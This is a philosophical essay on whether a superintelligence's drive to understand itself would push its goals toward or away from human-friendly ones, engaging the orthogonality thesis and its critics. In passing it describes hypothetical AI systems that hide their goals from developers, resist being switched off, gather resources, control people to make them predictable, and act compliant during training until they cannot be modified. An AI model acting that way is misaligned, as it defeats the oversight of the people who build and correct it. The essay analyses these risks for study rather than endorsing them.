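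Someone who asked an AI for worthwhile happiness might have to correct it repeatedly. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive constant rewards. When she explains that she meant human happiness, it proposes a brain with a wire in its pleasure center. When she rejects that too, it proposes a person living in a simulation among friends who don't exist. The AI learns something from each correction that it couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

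On this view, facts differ from values because a few rules, such as preferring simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, help us learn many kinds of facts. These rules helped our ancestors find fruit and later helped astronomers predict the planets. If values have no such simple core, an AI that behaves well in familiar situations may behave badly in new ones. Leaving out even a small part of a description of values could also ruin the result. For example, a description might cover everything about a good life except that someone has to be conscious to enjoy it.

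If Yudkowsky is right, a preference for short goals favors alien goals over human-friendly ones. If each extra bit in a goal's description halved the goal's chance of surviving, a friendly goal 20 bits longer than an alien one would be about a million times less likely to survive. Nobody has shown that a drive toward self-understanding would produce such a strong preference, and a conditional aim wouldn't produce one at all. But a maximized aim would at least push toward shorter goals.

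### A short pointer to people

One reply is that a friendly goal could refer to people and leave the machine to find out what they value, as in "do what these people would want on reflection," instead of describing those values itself. A superintelligence would need a detailed model of people anyway to predict what they do. The goal might then add only a few dozen bits, based on Carlsmith's estimate of how many it takes to point to a concept.

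Yudkowsky's claim allows for this, since it covers only goals that directly describe how the world should be. He proposed an indirect goal himself in 2004, roughly to do what humanity would want if we knew more and thought more clearly. In *Machines learning values* (2020), the philosopher Steve Petersen discusses a shorter example from Bostrom, an AI whose goal is to realize the values described in a sealed envelope. *Value systematization* suggests how a machine might arrive at an indirect goal without anyone writing it down. An AI that valued both obedience and human morality might come to see them as cases of doing what the human would have wanted in some idealized setting.

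But someone still has to decide whose wants count, including whether to count those of children not yet born, people in comas and software copies of people. The meaning of "on reflection" is also unclear. A woman who wants to stay in the strict religious community where she grew up might want to leave if she read all its critics, then want to return if she lived for thirty years among strangers. If she had lived among the strangers first, the critics might not have impressed her. Petersen treats which values a superintelligence should learn as a separate problem from how it could learn them.

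If there were 100 of these questions, each with a yes or no answer, answering them would add only 100 bits to the goal. But there would be about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, all the same length, so a preference for short goals would give no reason to choose a good set over a terrible one. It would also give no reason to choose "what these people would want" over "what these people would dread." The pointer reply therefore removes most of the disadvantage that simplicity seemed to give friendly goals, without giving them an advantage.

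A machine that wanted to be as intelligible as possible might also answer the questions badly. While Bostrom's envelope stays closed, the machine has reason to be careful, because harming people would probably violate whatever goals are written inside. But it also can't predict what it will be working on next year. It could know sooner by settling on a guess about those goals, just as it could settle on a bridge design before finding the best one.

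Petersen describes a related danger called "thinkful wishing," the reverse of wishful thinking, in which we adjust our desires to suit what we believe we can get, like someone who decides that he never wanted the grapes he can't reach. He cites work by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showing that one type of value-learning AI has an incentive to bias its evidence toward goals that are easier to satisfy. A machine that maximizes an aim might similarly favor interpretations that make its own conduct easier to foresee. For example, it might take "these people" to mean the ones who always want the same thing.

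### Petersen's ethical paperclip maximizer

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), Petersen argued that vague goals could lead a superintelligence to become ethical. Even "maximize paperclips" is vague, because it leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, or clips that nobody could use because all the paper and people had been made into clips. Since programmers can't answer every such question in advance, the machine would have to work out what its final goal is.

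Petersen traces the argument that nobody can learn a final goal back to Hume. On this argument, a machine would need a standard to judge whether one version of its goal is better than another, and that standard would be its real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard, because it can guide the machine's reasoning but is too formal to be a goal itself. The machine would look for a version of its goal that fits together and fits its beliefs. It couldn't coherently both require and forbid clips under 20 nanometers, or plan to make clips from a material it knew did not exist.

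Petersen then argues that an agent's goals must also be coherent over time. His example is Hortense, a character invented by the philosopher Sharon Street. Like Parfit's imaginary man, Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she schedules surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes, she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan, she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self would know every detail of the plot. Petersen concludes that a coherent plan requires some cooperation with one's future selves.

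Software that can copy itself and exchange memories has no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor with the same goal. A paperclip maximizer would therefore try to ensure that its successors shared its goal. Petersen adds that the same reasoning should also apply backward. The machine is itself a successor of its human designers, so it should interpret its goal in light of theirs. They presumably wanted something to hold paper together, so the machine would make useful paperclips.

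The designer might instead want to turn everyone into paperclips. Petersen replies that the machine would recognize her as a successor of other people, who had goals of their own. It would find no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's, and would have to look for a coherent way to act on all of them. He thinks this search is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen gives this story only about a 30 percent chance of being right, because it depends on many claims all being true. Six independent claims that are each 82 percent likely, for example, have about a 30 percent chance of all being true. By 2020 he was calling the comfort in his argument "pretty cold."

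The backward step seems the weakest. A paperclip maximizer wants its successors to share its goal because they will then make more paperclips. Adopting its designers' goals doesn't usually lead to more paperclips, and we saw in the story of the aliens who designed our DNA that people can learn what a designer intended without caring about it. Petersen could answer that a machine with a vague goal doesn't yet have a definite one to protect, so its designers' intentions help determine what the goal is. This would work if the machine understood "paperclips" as an attempt to express what its designers meant. But it could also decide that staples count and start making those. It could explain and predict its behavior either way, so a drive to understand itself wouldn't determine which it did.

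A machine could also make goals coherent more easily by leaving some out. If a million people want conflicting things, finding a fair compromise could take a very long time, but the machine could avoid the conflict by consulting only one of them.

Petersen concedes that his argument doesn't cover goals so simple that the machine has nothing to learn. If developers specified the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, a machine that wanted as many of those as possible might never need to ask why anyone wanted them. A machine with a strong preference for simple goals would tend to end up with such a goal. So even if coherence favors friendly goals, as Petersen argues, a preference for simplicity could prevent that effect.

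### Making sense to one another

Velleman's reason for expecting something like morality depends on how people understand each other. In his replies to critics, he says that a community's way of life "will take on the shape of a morality," and he explains why in *Foundations for Moral Relativism* (first published in 2013).

He begins with people's drive to live with others, which requires them to understand others and be understood. Conversations move quickly, so people assume that others believe and want roughly what they do themselves. To be understood in turn, each person has to make this assumption mostly true of herself. Members of a community therefore come to laugh at, take seriously and get angry about the same ordinary things. You can still be eccentric in some ways, such as being passionate about bottle caps, because you can pursue that hobby at home or with other enthusiasts. But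 if you regularly laughed at manhole covers, people would doubt that you had a sense of humor at all, rather than think you had an unusual one.

This alone would let a community settle on cruelty. Velleman gives two reasons to expect something better. The first is that human nature limits what people can agree on, since nearly everyone dislikes pain and enjoys company. The second is that people have to coordinate without anyone in charge, which favors arrangements that benefit everybody. He illustrates this with Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, each with one oar. A rider on a tandem bicycle is tempted to let the other do the pedaling, but a rower who slacks off turns the boat in circles. The rowers settle, without discussing it, on a level of effort that gets them across without exhausting either.

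Velleman is a relativist who denies that any particular moral rule must hold in every community. He expects only that we would recognize each community's way of life as a version of morality, though possibly an appalling one. Hazlett similarly describes Velleman as holding that rational agents feel some pressure toward shared, open and mutual ways of life but are not guaranteed to become moral.

Neither of Velleman's reasons clearly applies to a superintelligence. It wouldn't have human nature unless its training gave it something similar. In *Sociality and Solitude*, another chapter of the book, Velleman says that we value persons because of human nature, not because pure practical reason requires it. He also considers the possibility of "moral black holes," ways of life that contain nothing we would recognize as right or wrong. He looks for comfort in the thought that these may be very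 far from any actual human way of life, but a machine's way of life might be much closer to them.

A superintelligence also might not need to share our attitudes to understand us. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we could never interpret people without assuming that they are largely like us, however much time we had. Velleman relies on the more modest claim that we need this assumption in practice because we have to interpret people in real time. A machine that could study a person's whole history between two words of a conversation would have much less need for it. While the machine depended on people's cooperation, it would have reason to seem ordinary to them, but it could pretend. Velleman allows that someone may have strong motives for hiding his thoughts from others, as long as he remains intelligible to "the minimal community consisting of himself," which might be the only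 community a superintelligence with no equals has.

A more serious problem for the argument is that a powerful machine could get people to behave in ways it understood without offering them anything. Velleman says that people's agreement on a way of life must come from "spontaneous, unmanaged coordination." The rowers cooperate on fair terms because neither can get across alone. A rower with an outboard motor wouldn't need the other, and galley slaves rowed in time because an overseer made them.

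A machine with a maximized aim, one that wanted above all to foresee its own conduct, might even have a motive to simplify people. Suppose it does whatever people request, and each request is equally likely to be any of 1,000 kinds. To foresee what it will do next, it needs about 10 bits of information to identify the kind of request. If it allowed people to make only two kinds, it would need one bit. Over a million requests, it would save about nine million bits, while the earlier machine saved 180 bits by adopting a simpler goal. It might therefore gain far more from simplifying people than from simplifying itself. A machine with only a conditional aim would have no such motive, since it would understand what it was doing whichever request arrived.

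Velleman's argument would apply better to several superintelligences of similar power. None could control the others, so they might develop a shared way of life that benefited all of them. But people would benefit only if the machines needed something from them. The argument might also apply to a machine early on, when it still depended on people, and the cooperative habits it formed then could outlast that dependence.

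### Caligula and the landlord

Street invented Hortense while arguing that people can be perfectly coherent and still have very strange concerns. Another of her characters belongs to a species that changes psychologically every seven days. On Tuesdays he still feels pain, but it doesn't bother him. Like Hortense, he would choose a painful operation on a Tuesday over a milder one on a Wednesday, but he wouldn't have to hire thugs, because his Tuesday self wouldn't object. Coherence therefore rules out Hortense's conflict with herself but not indifference to future Tuesdays. Petersen agrees that this man is coherent, and adds that his concern seems less strange if we see him as always avoiding distress.

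The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagines Caligula as a perfectly coherent agent who wants as much suffering as possible. Gibbard was responding to Christine Korsgaard, who defends the Kantian view that anyone who seeks a consistent policy for acting is thereby committed to morality. Caligula's preferences needn't conflict, and one principle can unify them all. He can explain everything he does, and he would resist becoming kinder because that would reduce suffering. If we replace "suffering" with "happiness," we get a utilitarian whose goals are just as simple, coherent and stable, so a pressure that depends only on these properties couldn't favor the utilitarian over Caligula.

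But Caligula's goal is cruel, not alien. He pays close attention to people because he wants them to suffer. The comparison shows that the pressure wouldn't favor kind goals over cruel ones, but not whether it would favor goals that concern people over goals like making paperclips.

The same problem arises with ordinary vices. In *Are intelligible agents square?* (2014), Rees argues that growing more vicious can also make someone easier for other people to understand, which counts against Velleman's social argument as well. For example, a landlord might evict 95 of every 100 tenants who pay late and forgive the other five, for no reason that he or his tenants can identify. Everyone would understand him better if he treated all 100 the same way, but he would have to change 95 decisions to forgive them all and only five to evict them all.

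Hazlett imagines a committed racist who couldn't make sense of herself if she shared a drinking fountain with people she despises. On his reading of Velleman, practical reason wouldn't require her to share it. Velleman could reply that her prejudice may conflict with other things she cares about, and that she might eventually understand herself better by giving it up. Whether that is so depends on what else she cares about.

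A drive to act more consistently with its main tendencies would make a mostly good agent better and a mostly bad one worse. A landlord who forgave 95 late payers and evicted five, for example, would become kinder. Whether the drive would help or harm people overall therefore depends on which tendencies machines are likely to start with.

### Five goals compared

The table compares five goals a superintelligence might have. Its entries are inferences from the definitions and examples above, and they assume that the machine already has the concepts it needs.

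| Goal | Simple? | Coherent? | Stable? | Self-predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | Yes, once it has an exact definition of a paperclip | Yes, everything serves one end | Probably, since losing the goal would mean fewer paperclips | It can foresee its goal, but often not its choices |
| Pleasure | Fairly, but it must settle whose pleasure counts | Yes, if it can compare different pleasures | Probably, unless another goal would produce more pleasure | Almost completely if it wants only its own pleasure, less if it wants everyone's |
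| Power | Fairly, though what gives power varies with the situation | Yes, but it may have to choose between kinds of power | Probably, since changing the goal could mean less power | Poorly if it has rivals, who gain by surprising it |
| Obedience | Yes, once it knows whom to obey and what counts as an order | Only as coherent as the orders | Only until someone orders it to want something else | Only as well as it can predict the orders |
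| Human flourishing | Only if it uses a pointer to people | Only if it can weigh freedom, health and other goods against each other | Probably, though its idea of flourishing may change as people do | It can foresee its goal, but its choices depend on what people do |

The goal of making paperclips does well on simplicity, coherence and stability, and none of these properties depends on what happens to people. A machine that wanted only its own pleasure might be even more predictable. If its pleasure were a reward signal, it could set the signal to its maximum and then do little except protect it. Researchers call this wireheading, and Petersen compares it to wishful thinking. Such a machine would closely resemble the one that sits still.

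Human flourishing and obedience are harder to predict than paperclips because they depend on people, who change their minds and surprise each other. A machine that maximized its understanding of itself would have some reason to avoid such goals and prefer goals about things that stay as it left them. This would be true even if it could describe human flourishing as briefly as paperclips, by referring to it instead of spelling it out. The machine could make people more predictable by controlling them, but people under that much control would hardly be flourishing.

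For a machine with only a conditional aim, none of these differences would rule a goal out. It could understand itself as an obedient servant or a paperclip maker, and would not need to rank them. Apart from rare cases, such as a goal that depends on a false belief, its drive to understand itself would be nearly neutral between goals.

### Where the machine starts

If the selection is neutral between friendly and alien goals, it leaves the odds of a friendly goal unchanged, so those odds depend only on how the machine first got its goals. Even if the selection isn't neutral, how it got them can matter more than the selection. Suppose training on human writing raised the odds of a friendly goal from 1:99 to 1:1. If friendly goals were then half as likely as alien ones to survive the machine's reflection, the odds would fall only to 1:2.

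These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much training on human writing improves the odds. Such training does give a machine concepts of people and what they want, which make a short pointer possible. But a machine could have these concepts without aiming to give people what they want. Human writing also describes both tyrants and nurses, and a machine could learn to imitate either. The experiments by Tice and colleagues suggest that the choice of text can affect which of these characters a model takes on, at least in small models choosing between written options.

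Machines with similar starting values could end up with very different goals. *Value systematization* suggests that an AI that valued obedience and human morality might come to want what people would have wanted, while one that valued obedience and appearing trustworthy might come to want high reward. Both machines could have learned their values from people, and both would find their new goals intelligible, so self-understanding alone would not lead the second machine toward the first one's goal.

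Velleman thinks communities can have good reasons to change, but that a change guided by reasons is "path-dependent: where it ends up depends on where it began." Two communities could both come to understand themselves better and still live by different moralities. Machines that began with different motives should also be able to understand themselves fully without coming to agree.

If superintelligences tried to make their descriptions of themselves as short as possible, even by replacing motives they already had, they might end up with the same few goals despite very different histories. That would help people if the machines had started with alien goals and the simplest goals happened to be friendly. But a machine that had learned from human writing to care about people would be as willing to give up that concern as any other motive that made its description longer.

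## What this does to risk arguments based on orthogonality

People who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe often appeal to the orthogonality thesis. If a drive toward self-understanding influenced a superintelligence's goals, their warnings might seem to rest on a mistake. To see whether they do, we can write the argument out:

1. People may build a superintelligence, and they would then be unable to control it.
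2. Its final goals could be bad for humans.
3. Most final goals would give it reasons to gain resources and to resist any change to those goals.
4. There is therefore a serious possibility of catastrophe.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, give a shorter version with two parts, the claim about control and the orthogonality thesis. The claim about resources is Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which explains why a machine with no hostility toward people might still harm them. A machine whose goal was to count the grains of sand on every beach could use the electricity that hospitals need, and it would have reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

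For its conclusion to follow, the argument needs some reason to think that bad goals are fairly likely, not just possible. A tossed coin could land on its edge, but that is too unlikely to plan for.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon object that the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that we couldn't control a superintelligence is about general intelligence, the ability to do everything the human mind can do, only better. The claim that intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding the means to a given goal. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true of its own kind of intelligence, but that we can't combine the two claims in one argument.

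Müller and Cannon illustrate this with games. A chess program plays superbly but has no information about anything outside the game, so it threatens no one. To become dangerous, it would have to step back from the game and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. People step back too. An adult playing chess with a small child may reflect that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could step back far enough to think of killing its opponents couldn't go a little further and ask whether winning matters.

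Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who accept the risk argument expect it to realize that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, but they don't expect it to think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider both thoughts but would have no reason to accept the second, because its present goal is the only standard it has for judging whether another goal is better. Müller and Cannon also suggest that the machine might realize that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. Häggström says this is false for a machine that cares only about winning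 at Go, because its utility depends only on the games it wins. He admits that this would be less clear if there were moral facts that didn't depend on anyone's goals.

Velleman's drive would give the machine another standard and a motive to apply it. The machine might ask why it wants to win at Go, the kind of reflection Müller and Cannon expect from a general intelligence. But it would be asking whether its conduct makes sense, and it could answer by looking at how it was trained. Müller and Cannon also list "Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones" among the thoughts the machine seems unable to have. A machine with a maximized aim might come to accept that thought and still see nothing wrong with robbing the bank.

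### Knowing what is right and caring about it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the premise that a superintelligence could have bad goals. He first considers the suggestion that moral ability and general intelligence develop together. Peter Railton, also a philosopher, supports this with evidence that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones. If Railton is right, it may be hard to build a highly intelligent machine that can't tell right from wrong.

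Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not abilities. A superintelligence might write better books on ethics than any human and give excellent moral advice, yet have no desire to follow that advice. If it wants only paperclips, its moral knowledge gives it no motive to do anything else.

Some philosophers accept moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. If both views are true and people can discover these truths, a superintelligence would presumably know them and have some motivation to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward realism, and about 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism.

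Dung grants the strongest form of internalism but thinks it offers no protection against a dangerous AI. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give all the right answers without caring about any of them. They just deny that she is making real moral judgments. They would say the same about a machine that said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips. The machine would be just as dangerous whether or not its statement counted as a moral judgment.

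Dung says that an opponent of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a machine needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain problem-solving abilities. Suppose someone showed this for self-understanding, perhaps by proving that no machine could carry out plans lasting several years unless it wanted to make sense to itself. Intelligence would then require a particular motive. But that motive works by reinforcing or opposing other motives, and because it is a conditional aim, it is compatible with nearly all of them. For example, a machine that needed this motive to plan could still plan to make paperclips.

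### Possible, easy and likely

The weakest reading of the orthogonality thesis is that for almost any goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal is possible. This can be true even if a drive to understand itself leads an agent to favor intelligible goals. Designers could omit the drive, and a machine that had it could still understand itself as a maker of paperclips.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* gives an argument that makes this reading especially hard to refute. Suppose people could build an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. They could connect it to an AI of ordinary intelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI would use the oracle to find which of its available actions would lead to the most paperclips, then take that action. Together they would form a superintelligent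 paperclip maximizer, although neither part would need to understand itself.

Armstrong also distinguishes two ways the thesis might fail for the machines we build. Incompleteness is the claim that no superintelligence we build could have certain large categories of goals. Convergence is the stronger claim that all such machines would end up with one of a few goals. The drive to self-understanding might make either claim true of machines that have it. But as Armstrong points out, designers with a goal of their own would try to prevent their machines' goals from changing in this way. If a designer wanted paperclips and knew that self-understanding would lead her machine to abandon them, she would try to leave the drive out.

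The strong reading of the orthogonality thesis is that a capable agent faces no difficulty in pursuing a goal beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. A drive for self-understanding would limit this claim if it favored intelligible goals and capable minds couldn't do without it. A paperclip maximizer that also tried to maximize its self-understanding might exchange paperclips for a goal that made its future easier to foresee. Its designers would have to prevent this, a difficulty they wouldn't face with a machine that already wanted to sit still. If the maximizer sought self-understanding only conditionally, the extra difficulty would be slight.

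The forum post *orthogonality is expensive* also argues that full generality takes a prohibitive amount of resources, whereas an agent specialized for one goal can ignore features of the world that don't matter to that goal. This is a good reason not to build a single mind that could take on any goal, but the strong reading doesn't require such a mind. One machine could specialize in paperclips and another in stamps, and the argument gives no reason to think the first would be harder to build than the second.

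On the likelihood reading of orthogonality, we can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence. A maximized aim would make some goals more likely than others, so we could better predict a machine's goals if we knew it had such an aim. But we might still be able to infer very little from its intelligence alone. To challenge the likelihood reading, we would also have to show that more intelligent machines are more likely to have a maximized aim, or at least that they are better at acting on it. Nobody has shown that they are more likely to have one, but they are plausibly better at acting on it, because a superintelligence could rewrite its motives more easily than a person can.

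### Oblique goals

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued in 2024 that intelligence affects goals even without a special drive. Her obliqueness thesis lies between the strong form of orthogonality and what she calls diagonality, the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks that goals change as an agent becomes more intelligent, but don't all end up in the same place. She doubts that we can divide a mind neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay the same.

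One of her reasons is that more intelligent agents have different concepts, and some old goals don't survive the change, such as an explorer's goal of reaching the edge of the earth. Another is that a mind with little computing power can't weigh every possible outcome, so its preferences will be somewhat disorderly, while a very intelligent mind has more reason and more ability to avoid money pumps. Some combinations of intelligence and preferences would therefore be awkward. But Thornley's work suggests that even a very intelligent agent may be able to protect itself from money pumps without complete preferences.

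She also argues that different combinations of beliefs and values can often explain the same behavior. Suppose two machines must each decide whether to run a factory outdoors. The first thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a storm and counts storm damage as a loss of 8. The second thinks the chance is one in three and counts the damage as a loss of 4. If a day's work in fair weather is worth g, the first machine runs the factory when 0.8g > 0.2 × 8, and the second when ⅔g > ⅓ × 4. Both conditions simplify to g > 2, so the machines always make the same decision. Someone who saw only their decisions couldn't tell which machine thought a storm was more likely and which counted the damage as a greater loss.

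Taylor considers this weaker than her argument about consistency, and further learning can reveal the difference. If both machines studied the weather records and concluded that the chance of a storm was 10 percent, the first would run the factory whenever g was above 0.89, and the second whenever g was above 0.44. The thresholds would differ because the machines would still care about damage to different degrees.

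Velleman's drive would be a good example of what Taylor has in mind, because an agent's beliefs about itself would help determine what it did. She doesn't claim that intelligence would make goals better. One commenter pointed out to her that unless superintelligences all end up with the same values, it matters as much as ever which values they have.

### Selection for intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, cites Taylor with approval and goes further. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that we shouldn't expect one to emerge from training, competition and self-modification. The machine would have to preserve the concept of a paperclip through many changes in its understanding of physics. It would also have to compete with machines that valued intelligence for its own sake and didn't have this extra work.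 The post argues that those machines would win over time, and that they would want more intelligence rather than paperclips or human morality.

A tiny handicap can be decisive if the competition lasts long enough. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a machine that values intelligence increases its resources by 10 percent a year, while the extra work limits a paperclip maximizer to 9.9 percent. If they start out equal, the first will have about 2.5 times the resources of the second after 1,000 years and about 8,900 times as much after 10,000.

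But the paperclip maximizer might have no significant handicap. It could put off making paperclips, do whatever made it grow fastest, and return to paperclips when it had no rivals left. The post allows that a machine might win early and then suppress all competitors, and calls this the real crux. It answers that such a machine would still have to police its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't foresee, which would take a great deal of intelligence. That seems right, but a machine can use its intelligence this way without wanting intelligence for its own sake.

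Competition also may not favor intelligence. A commenter mentioned ants, which thrive because they suit their surroundings well. If small programs could copy themselves using very few resources, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing ones might do better than a few very clever ones.

Other commenters thought the post had misunderstood the orthogonality thesis. One replied that the thesis, in both its weak and strong forms, concerns the agents that someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch. He said it doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from a competition, which he thought was obviously false. A defender of the post answered that people do use the thesis this way. They cite it in reply to suggestions that an AI would adopt some complex and interesting goal instead of paperclips, as though it settled what the AI would probably want.

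The orthogonality thesis, as usually formulated, is about which agents are possible, so evidence about competition doesn't refute it. For the same reason, anyone arguing that a catastrophe is likely needs other evidence about which goals machines will have.

Competition of this kind would also work against a maximized aim. A machine that refused to build a smarter successor because it couldn't predict the successor's behavior would fall behind machines that built one anyway. A conditional aim would be much less of a disadvantage, since it gives the machine no reason to refuse.

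### Why denying the thesis might not make us safer

If Armstrong's convergence claim were true and every superintelligence came to want a universe full of squiggles, the orthogonality thesis would be false of the machines we could build. Building one would still be about as dangerous as it could be, because the risk argument requires that bad goals be possible, and this convergence would make a bad goal certain.

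Selection for intelligible goals could strengthen other steps of the risk argument even if it contradicted the likelihood reading of the orthogonality thesis. If it favored short descriptions, it might favor goals that left people out, or goals with a very broad scope, as in Ngo's argument about squiggles. A machine whose goal was to keep one warehouse tidy might need a dozen robots, but one whose goal was to keep everything tidy could use all the steel and energy it could get. If the selection also favored stable goals, developers would find it harder to correct a mistake in those goals.

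*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* predicts convergence but says it wouldn't help us either. A machine that wanted ever more intelligence would have uses for land, power stations and water that people also need.

The premise about resources may still hold for a machine with a maximized aim, even one that only wants to sit still or run a lighthouse on a strict timetable. Its routine would need very little, but people might interrupt it, and the machine could predict its future better if it made sure they couldn't. It might then want walls, guards and a reliable power supply, or control over anyone who could surprise it. How much it took would depend on how much certainty it wanted. The premise is unchanged for a machine with a conditional aim, since a machine that makes paperclips can easily explain why it is buying up steel.

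Self-understanding could in principle help people keep control, because a machine that could describe its own goals accurately could warn its developers in time to change them. But the drive to understand itself doesn't give the machine a motive to tell anyone. A machine that wanted paperclips could keep quiet so that nobody would interfere, and still understand exactly why it was doing so.

### An example with odds

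How selection among goals affects risk depends on how strong the selection is and which goals it favors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that when training ends, the odds are 3 to 1 that a machine has a human-friendly goal rather than an alien one. The machine then reflects on its goals, and each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight.

| Length of the friendly goal | Odds of a friendly goal afterward | Probability |
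|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer than the alien goal | 3 to 1,024, or about 1 to 341 | 0.3% |
| 2 bits longer | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| The same length | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 10 bits shorter | 3,072 to 1 | 99.97% |

A conditional aim may leave the odds at 3 to 1 in every row, because the machine can understand itself with either goal and so has no reason to prefer the shorter one.

A difference of 10 bits is very small. In the example of the machine that helps with or refuses requests, the two goals differed by 180 bits, and describing them in other concepts could have reversed even that difference. Someone who expected a strong preference for short goals might therefore have no idea whether it would help or harm us, in which case learning about it should remove most of whatever confidence she had. Suppose she started out 75 percent confident that the machine's goal would be friendly, and thought the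 friendly goal equally likely to be 10 bits longer or 10 bits shorter than the alternative. Her estimate would be 0.3 percent in the first case and 99.97 percent in the second, which average to about 50 percent, so she should become more worried. If she had started at 25 percent, the same calculation would again have given about 50 percent, and she should have become less worried.

A weaker preference for simplicity would change the odds much less. If each extra bit reduced a goal's weight by 1 percent instead of 50 percent, a friendly goal 10 bits longer than the alien one would still have odds of about 2.7 to 1.

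### Would training produce the drive?

Everything so far assumes that the machine has a drive to understand itself, but current training methods don't aim to produce one. Dung observes that in standard reinforcement learning, where a system learns to increase a numerical reward, developers can choose almost any reward and train the system to get very good at obtaining it. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing as their designers intended, and they don't need any sense of why they are doing it.

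Dung takes this as some evidence that a system's final goals and its intelligence can vary independently. He leaves open whether the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence could also come from many different rewards, and whether his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways. People also disagree about whether a system comes to want its reward. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* endorses the view that reward shapes a mind without necessarily becoming its goal.

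The behavioral selection model, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats an AI's behavior as the product of many patterns of thought. A pattern gains influence when the behavior it causes does well in training and loses influence when that behavior does badly. The model doesn't assume that the AI wants its reward. On this model, training would strengthen a drive toward self-understanding only if the drive led to behavior that training rewards, or came along with something else that did.

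Training might favor a drive toward simple, coherent and predictable goals on long tasks. Suppose a programming agent tells its colleagues that it will repair the database first and leave the website alone until Thursday. They can plan around this if the agent does what it said, so developers would have reason to reward it for doing so. In an invented example, agents with the drive succeed at 91 percent of their tasks and agents without it at 90 percent. If each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its success rate, the influence of the pattern with the drive will roughly triple relative to the pattern without it over 100 rounds.

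But a simple habit of keeping to announced plans would succeed just as well. Training of this kind can't distinguish between motives that always produce the same behavior, so it would favor the habit as much as the drive. The habit is probably easier to learn, since it doesn't require the agent to care whether it can explain itself.

Developers could reward models directly for describing their intentions accurately, as Ngo suggests. This comes closer to selecting for the drive Velleman describes, which is an agent's desire to make sense to itself whether or not anyone else asks what it is doing. But the people or programs grading these descriptions can usually judge only whether they sound right and match the model's visible behavior. A model could therefore do well by learning what graders find convincing, without acquiring that drive.

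Training on human writing is another possible source of the drive. If people have it, it probably shows in their diaries, novels and excuses, and a model that learns to imitate them may pick up something similar. But the model could instead learn only how people talk when they are making sense of themselves, without acquiring the drive.

A system that is reluctant to do what it can't explain could also lose rewards in training. Suppose a system that designs medicines finds a molecule that works, but can't say why it chose it. If the drive made the system discard the molecule, it would lose the reward to another system that submitted the molecule. A conditional aim needn't be so demanding. The system could understand itself as submitting whatever did best in its simulations, even without understanding the chemistry. With a maximized aim, it would lose far more reward, because it would prefer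 routine problems whose solutions it could foresee, and developers mostly want help with the hard ones.

Training for results should therefore weaken a maximized aim more than a conditional one. But the maximized aim is the one that could substantially change the odds in the table. It might survive in a system that knew it was in training and worked on hard problems only until nobody could modify it. Such a system would have to spend all of its training on the kind of work it found hardest to predict.
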